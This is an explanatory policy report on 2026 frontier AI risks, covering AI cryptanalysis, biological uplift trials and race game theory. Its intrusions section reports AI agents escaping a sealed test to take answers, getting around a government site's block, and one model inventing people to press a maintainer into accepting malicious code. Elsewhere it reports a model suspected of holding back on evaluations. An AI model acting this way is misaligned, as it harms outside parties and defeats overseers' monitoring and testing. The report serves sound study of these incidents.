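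Reviewers expect candidate algorithms to fail. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) notes that researchers broke an earlier one in about an hour on a laptop. The work on HAWK was new in its price and in the kind of help the model needed. It took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees, and people mostly managed the project and checked computations, which required little expertise in cryptography. A criminal group with access to the model could afford that.

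The episode is also the clearest example of AI helping defenders, because the flaw was found before anyone depended on the method. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, the cryptographer Matthew Green says this is an excellent time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its old encryption methods, so experts can discard weak candidates and trust the remaining ones more. He makes an exception for AI undermining all of the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on.

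On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems already in use. The NSA and two other US agencies judged that recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, WSOC-TV reported in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a discovery and called it new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

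The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement that announced no pause. "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries," they wrote, as quoted in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, they had restricted access to the findings internally, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards against customers using their models for the same purpose.

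The NSA has a reasonable case for its request. Once a company has worked out an attack, somebody can steal it. The agency also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied. But the companies and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argue that other people will find the same weaknesses, and that defenders are better off hearing about them first.

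Which side is right depends on how far ahead the American companies are in this kind of research, which no published test measures. If their lead is similar to the four to seven months that AISI found for hacking, a pause would barely delay rivals' discoveries, if at all, and defenders would lose their warning. If the lead is several years, a pause would have less of a downside and would delay a dangerous result for longer.

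The warning has already prompted some companies to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which relies on different mathematics that these weaknesses do not affect. US and British authorities had set a goal of completing the move by the start of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Whitehouse estimates that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already has this protection. The rest will include traffic from organisations that are slow to replace their systems.

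### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real systems without a human attacker directing them. They did so while carrying out ordinary assignments, mostly during tests.

In July, OpenAI was testing models in an environment that was meant to be sealed. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to take the answers to the test. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, reports that a later investigation found the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July. In August it admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

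OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found an earlier case. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation requested information from an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's health insurance programme. When the site blocked the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. OpenAI says these held aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no sign of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

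The delay angered ministers more than the damage did. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell the agency responsible. It wrote to a public mailbox meant for reports of security flaws, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, that it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. That may justify some of the delay, but it does not explain the choice of mailbox, and the newest incident-reporting laws set deadlines of hours or days.

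Australian agencies were slow too. Nobody there had noticed the intrusion, and the agency took five days to pass OpenAI's message to the country's signals intelligence service. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and to consider whether anyone had broken the law. It also asked officials to move the data off the old portal.

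The UK case occurred in AISI's own tests. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine on which agents were attempting a simulated break-in, and they stopped all the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

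The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a set-up mistake led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but other agents behaved similarly even when they had everything they needed.

AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation by replaying the incident and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked whether an attack would do harm, the model often answered that it would, and then attacked anyway. In some replays it also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but it never made the opposite mistake, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety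 institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This wide spread suggests that training can substantially reduce the behaviour. The problem doesn't appear to be confined to one developer. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this sort in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

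Anthropic had also found problems in its own tests. It believed it was running models in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up let the models reach real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 records, but did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

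| Incident | When it happened | When the tester noticed | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | Agency 10 September, public 24 September |
| UK institute's test | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these cases as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents escaped, Anthropic's had internet access by accident, and AISI's had it by design. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin told Scientific American. The time it took to discover the incidents supports his point. AISI was not watching its tests as they ran, but its general security monitoring raised an alarm within days. The two companies learned of the other incidents in the table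 only by searching old records months later. AISI is now adding live monitoring and will have to justify internet access each time.

On 4 August, the day AISI published its findings, representatives of the leading AI companies met White House officials to discuss government testing of models before release. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had already sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Forkast, Lieu argued that the British case made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year.

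None of these intrusions did much damage, but they matter for international policy because a safety test in one country led to a break-in at a government website in another. That government had no part in designing the test and no reliable way to hear about the result.

### Do defenders gain more?

Optimists make a serious argument that if models can eventually catch most mistakes before release, software should become much safer than it was when people checked it by hand. Defenders can examine their own source code, which outsiders often can't see, and can do so before they release a product. Repairing a flaw removes it for every attacker, whereas an attacker who finds one gains only until somebody else finds it too. The withdrawal of HAWK and the large number of repairs at Microsoft both fit this account.

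On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter that accepts part of this argument. They described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. But they also warned that organisations have only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants will face a large number of attacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies that signed sell the models, so they have a commercial reason to stress how useful the models are for defence. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have no such reason, and they gave a similar timescale in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

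The optimists are probably right about large companies that maintain their own software and have early access to the best models. Their argument is weakest for those who depend on others to fix their systems. A lead of four to seven months is plenty of time to fix a browser but far too little for hospital equipment that runs for 15 years. The Medicare portal was also an old system, and its owners sensibly moved the data elsewhere, but a small town's water company may not have the money or staff to do the same.

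People also remain important to the defence. A maintainer rejected the malicious code in the UK incident, but AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Maintainers with thousands of reports to review will find it harder to stay vigilant.

A country can shorten its own *R* by paying for upgrades and retiring old systems, but it has less control over *L*. In June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to suspend access. When the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, Anthropic could offer Fable 5 widely with its cyber safeguards on, but it restored Mythos 5 only for a limited group of approved American organisations. A foreign water company could still benefit when an American firm repaired software they both used, but it had to use a weaker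 model to search for flaws in the control systems it had built itself.

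## How much do models help with biological and chemical weapons?

Growing a virus takes much longer than testing a cyberattack and requires equipment that few people own, and someone who fails may never learn why. Written advice therefore covers a smaller share of the work in biology than in hacking, and its effect is harder to measure. Evaluators have tried written tests, expert judgement after hours of probing a model, and randomised trials that compare people with and without a model. The trials provide the best evidence of uplift, but few exist because they are slow and expensive.

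Most of this work concerns biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company focuses on biological tests, and uses the results to rate a model for chemistry too, because biological threats could be more severe. Unlike a toxic chemical, a pathogen can spread from person to person. Because of this focus on biology, there is much less public evidence about chemical weapons.

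### Written tests

The best-known test is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It covers practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment went wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. A list of five statements allows 32 answers, so a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time. This helps to explain why experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the leading model of early 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

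Newer models have moved further ahead. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026. The model also beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, including one on facts that only a handful of specialists know.

Results like these depend partly on how evaluators ask the question. In July 2025, OpenAI gave its models 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI also removed the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures, so that models had to work out the correction themselves. Every model scored below 42%, the median for nineteen scientists with doctorates who took the same test.

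Whoever writes a test question has also already noticed that something is wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the right terms. Someone new to a laboratory may not be able to do any of this. A high score shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not whether a beginner could get at that knowledge or use it.

### What experts found by probing the models

In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as malicious users and try to get dangerous help. OpenAI invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that had not been trained to refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It did almost as well as a specialist on questions that needed only knowledge, but it was weaker when it had to operate software or carry out a task online.

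The experts thought graduate students and researchers from related fields would gain the most, because they already had laboratory experience and could judge the answers. A beginner would still need practical skill. The model also made mistakes that could set back someone with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. In a separate exercise, experts from Signature Science found that the model summarised published work well but was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing new threats.

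Anthropic ran a more structured exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its November 2026 model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to the system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. But no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found that the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

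Red-teaming is more realistic than a written test because a person and a model work together for hours. But it usually has no comparison group, so the participants and graders have to imagine how the work would have gone without the model. The laboratory trial below suggests that people are not very good at this.

### Two trials with very different results

Two groups published randomised comparisons in February 2026. Both tested novices and used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

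Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people problems to solve in writing or on a computer. Ten participants from outside science alternated between using models and using only the internet, and 47 with a scientific background did one or the other. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people, mostly undergraduates, work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

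| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with models | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The novices with models beat experts on three of the four written tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. In the laboratory, four people with models finished the three core tasks, compared with five people without models.

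The laboratory result does not show that models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would finish, so the work was far harder than they expected, with or without help.

The smaller steps show a modest benefit. On the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference of 13.5 percentage points fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. They did this analysis after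 seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

### Why the advantage shrank at the bench

Manual skill is part of the explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch, often giving wrong genetic sequences or recommending the wrong materials. So although people with models asked for materials sooner, they were right about as often as people without them.

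The participants may not have used the models well, either. Forty percent of those who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better. In the written study, the models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so those novices were not making full use of the models' abilities either.

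Time probably matters as well, because a model's main advantage over a search engine is speed, which helps less over eight weeks than over an afternoon. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that by the end of the trial 95% of the people with models had a workable plan, compared with 80% of the others, and that one in ten of those with a plan could carry it out. Then 9.5% of the first group and 8% of the second would finish, or about seven people and six. A large advantage in knowledge can therefore almost disappear when most people fail at another step.

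During the trial, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it did. This is a reason to be cautious about the 13 participants in Anthropic's exercise who said they could not have managed without Mythos 5.2. They may well have been right that they needed it to meet a 16-hour deadline, but few of them could know what they would have achieved without it in a month.

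### Why the companies acted in 2025 without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do before results from either trial were available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included better protection against hackers and extra systems for detecting and refusing dangerous requests. The company's safety framework required these safeguards for a model that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had run uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, along with red-teaming and written tests, and its *System card* for the model concluded that the company could not rule out this level of help.

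Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. "We want to bias towards caution," he said. Anthropic could relax the safeguards if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

OpenAI did much the same in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could cross it without any one of them seeming important. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

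The argument for this approach is that a company that adds safeguards too early annoys some biologists but can loosen the filters later, while one that adds them too late may have helped someone cause irreversible harm. Conclusive proof is also hard to get, because no responsible researcher would ask novices to make a real weapon. Hong and colleagues had to use a harmless virus, separate the work into tasks and supply the materials.

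On the other hand, a company could say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any capable model, so this standard gives little guidance on when to stop adding restrictions. The laboratory trial suggests that the 2025 models helped novices less than the written tests had led people to fear. It does not show that the companies were wrong, because an uplift of up to 2.6 times was still plausible, and that estimate applied only to novices.

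### What the 2026 system cards say

OpenAI's High rating, once a precaution for one or two leading models, has become routine. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, applies it to all three models in that family, including the cheapest. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reported that both GPT-6.2 models received it in November. The rating now covers so many models that it no longer helps distinguish the more dangerous ones from the rest.

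The companies have therefore turned to their next thresholds. Anthropic now distinguishes CB-1, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which covers new ones. In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The worry in 2025 was about novices, who lack the laboratory and trained staff that well-resourced attackers may already have.

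Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, agrees with the conclusion but complains that the company has not said what result would have led it to a different one. The criticism is fair because outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends on a general impression of many test scores.

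OpenAI's equivalent level is "Critical". The company did not apply it to GPT-6.2 in biology, but has begun preparing for a model that reaches it. Evaluators disagreed about how far GPT-6.2 Astra had advanced. OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio found that the model had improved on some tests and got worse on others, and two leading experts thought it was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, because it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. That would be worrying, but small samples and differences between the tests could also explain the disagreement.

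Safeguards are uneven. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

Stricter filters can also hinder biology research. Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of Anthropic's newest model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This is the case even after biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version. Life science organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos version.

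### The same skill in medicine

Protein design is an example of what researchers could lose if the filters are too strict. Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells, and a medicine can work by attaching to one, such as a protein that some cancers use to hide from the immune system. To design a new protein that can do this, scientists need to find a shape that fits the target and a chemical sequence that folds into that shape. They have mostly relied on specialised AI models, which take considerable expertise to use.

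In November 2026, OpenAI showed that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do parts of this work by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reported that 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached to their target. Eighteen of these attached to one target and only one to another. In a separate test, the model redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that grip their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached.

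This is an early result, and a protein that attaches to its target in a test is still far from being a medicine. In the experiment with five targets, specialised models supplied the sequences and helped to choose which candidates to make. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model that OpenAI used for comparison, had reported higher hit rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* acknowledges that predicting a protein's complete structure remains a clear weakness. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models are partly repeating their training data. OpenAI responds that for one entirely new shape the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching.

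Even so, the work is a good example of a dual-use capability. OpenAI's researchers could switch the model from one protein task to another by changing the written instructions, without retraining it. This flexibility helps medical researchers, but as with hacking, a developer cannot easily remove only the harmful uses. The developer has to filter each request or check who is making it.

The people who benefited from GPT-6.2 were trained scientists working with a professional laboratory, so they could test hundreds of candidates and discard the nine in ten that failed. Novices do not have this advantage. SecureBio's staff likewise found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to supply judgement that the model lacked.

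### Rare attacks and expected harm

Sceptics can point out that conditions in the laboratory trial were unusually easy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, ready supplies, unlimited attempts and models with their safety filters switched off, yet only about one in 17 finished the core tasks. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials without attracting attention, join all the steps together and then cause harm with the result. Even when OpenAI warned about its coming models in June 2025, it accepted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one (reposted by the blog sunilm10, 2025).

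Very few people want to commit mass murder with a disease, and even fewer are willing to learn the biology needed to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its attempts to use biological agents failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people but fell far short of what the cult had hoped for. Sceptics see this as evidence that such weapons are very hard to make. It is also evidence that some people want to use them, and that a lack of expertise may have helped prevent more deaths.

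The usual reply to the sceptics is that a very unlikely event can still account for most of the expected harm if it is bad enough. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in a given year without models, *H* the number of deaths it would cause, and *u* the factor by which models raise the chance. The expected number of extra deaths per year is

$$p \times (u-1) \times H$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 10,000 without models. If models multiply that chance by a factor *u* of 1.4, the estimate for a typical task in the laboratory trial, they add 40 expected deaths a year. If *u* is 2.6, they add 160. In nearly every year no one would be killed, so a government that waited for casualties before acting would be too late to prevent the attack.

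This is a good argument for taking small probabilities seriously, but the answer depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is 1 in 10 million instead, an uplift of 1.4 adds 0.04 expected deaths a year, and the delays that safeguards cause to medical research could easily do more harm. Tests of models can narrow down *u*, but they provide almost no evidence about how many people have the intent, the materials and somewhere to work. Better estimates of *p* would have to come from police, intelligence agencies and the companies that sell laboratory supplies.

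The 1.4 figure may also be too low for today's models, for two reasons. The trial ended in August 2025, and the best score on Epoch AI's index has since risen from GPT-5's 150 to 174. The trial also left out trained people, whom the experts expected to benefit most. They are far fewer than novices, but each starts with a much better chance of success, so even a modest uplift could matter more.

Governments can reduce *p* without changing the models, for example by requiring suppliers to check who is ordering dangerous materials. This helps against every attacker, including those who never use AI. But an attacker may be able to order from a country with weaker checks, or download an open-weight model with no working filter, and an epidemic that started in one country would spread to others.

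## Why would countries and companies not act alone?

The simplest reason for governments to want common rules is that an epidemic starting in one country can spread to others. Supporters of coordination also argue that strict rules in one place may push development to another, and that any developer that stops to test loses ground to its competitors. The evidence is stronger for some of these arguments than for others, and they do not all support the same kind of agreement.

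### Harm that crosses borders

Suppose a safeguard costs a country 10 and prevents harm worth 100 worldwide. If only 8 of that 100 would fall at home, a government that counts only harm to its own citizens would not pay for the safeguard, although the world would gain 90. If 40 would fall at home, the same government would pay even without an agreement. The argument is therefore strongest where a country's developers could do damage that falls mostly on others. It is weaker for the United States, which has many computers and people of its own to protect.

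Most governments have a different problem because they have no leading developers to regulate. Nearly nine in ten of the notable models developed in 2024 came from the United States or China, according to figures in the report by Bengio and colleagues. A few of these models also underpin services in many countries, so a single fault can cause failures in all those countries. Kenya, for example, can patch its hospitals' software and check who orders dangerous materials, but it cannot make a company in California test its models.

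Cross-border harm gives most countries a good reason to want a say in how American and Chinese developers work, but it gives the United States and China much less reason to grant them one.

### Would strict rules push development elsewhere?

Regulatory arbitrage means moving a business to avoid stricter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes the case for dropping safety rules, recounts OpenAI's warning that arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. If so, a country that regulates alone would lose its AI industry while still being exposed to the risks of AI developed elsewhere.

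Europe is the obvious place to check whether AI regulation drives companies abroad. About 10% of the EU's scaleups (young, fast-growing companies) move abroad, around 85% of them to the United States, according to the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025). Nearly 30% of European start-ups worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. The AI Act cannot explain those moves because it became law only in 2024, and companies now considering a move mention access to markets and investment.

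The evidence against the Act itself is mostly anecdotal. An opinion piece, Encompass' *Europe's AI overregulation*, cites a contact who counted 136 start-ups that left within 18 months because of the Act, although much of it had not yet taken effect. It also cites the head of Siemens, who said that much of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of European regulation. Regulation has also led some companies to cut back their products, which is a real burden but different from leaving. In a survey covered by Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not.

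Better data exist for frontier models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases it found to regulation, mostly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. This is only weak evidence that the Act does not delay releases, because its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, after the period studied.

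A large market's rules can also spread beyond its borders. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* explains that companies may apply EU standards everywhere so that they can sell one product in every market. The Act also covers providers abroad if people in the EU use their systems' output. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company might avoid this by putting a human decision-maker between the AI system and the European customer, then arguing that the output came from a person.

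A developer that wants European customers therefore gains little by moving, so leakage is a weak objection to testing rules for products sold in a large market. It is a stronger objection to limits on training, which apply only where the computers are. Data centres full of advanced chips are hard to move, but a limit can fail even if none of them move, because rivals elsewhere can continue training.

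### Two developers who can test or rush

In this example, two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model fully or rush its release. Each cell below gives the outcome's value to A, then to B.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. A gains 1 by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both tested.

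A promise to test changes nothing here, because each company gains by breaking it. A penalty can. If *q* is the chance of catching a company that rushes and *F* is the fine, rushing stops paying when

$$q \times F > 1$$

With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 4, which is more than the lone rusher earns. With a 50% chance, it only has to exceed 2, so better inspection can replace harsher punishment.

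Customers might impose the penalty instead. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer caught being careless earns nothing, because nobody adopts its product. With the payoffs above, this would deter a company from rushing alone if the chance of being caught were over 25%. But if its rival is already rushing, even a small chance of earning 1 is better than the 0 it would get by testing. The threat of losing customers can therefore keep two companies careful only if neither has started rushing.

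Now suppose that testing together is worth more and rushing alone is worth less, perhaps because buyers pay extra for models they trust.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by testing if B tests, and still does better by rushing if B rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Neither company wants to cheat, and each worries only that the other will rush. A credible promise to test is enough, even if it isn't certain to be kept. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 4*p* to A and rushing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should test whenever *p* is above one half.

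The difference matters for policy because a stag hunt calls for reassurance, such as published test results, while a prisoner's dilemma calls for inspectors and fines.

### Which payoffs are closer to the truth?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) listed what makes cooperation easier: trust, large shared gains, small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. They also warned that the advantage of being first may be weak, since latecomers can learn from a pioneer's research and mistakes. If so, the payoff of 4 for rushing alone is too high.

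A disaster that would hurt the rusher works like a fine that nobody has to collect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out how large the risk must be. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race, $\alpha$ the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. For firms that start level, there are three cases:

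- If $\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing pays better than pacing and the firms cannot sustain a slower pace.
- If $\lambda$ lies between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing can both last, as in a stag hunt.
- If $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival never does, so permanent racing breaks down.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to $g = 0.75$, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a risk of 0.6 moves from the middle case to the last one. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

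Nobody has measured these quantities for real companies. In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their own profits, so they might race at a level of risk that the public would never accept. The most practical finding is that if firms can hide new AI models for a while before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle case, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short. AI companies do use their newest models internally before release, so the finding is a good argument for letting outsiders see what they have.

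Governments face a similar choice over superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines as machines that surpass people. The paper models two states that either pause or race, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds four possible worlds.

| World | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Each fears catastrophe more than defeat |
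| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure of the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

Preemption is most likely when the two rivals are nearly level. A pause becomes more likely if the rivals think losing control of AI would be more harmful, or if the winner would gain a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited. This concession is somewhat more credible because two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

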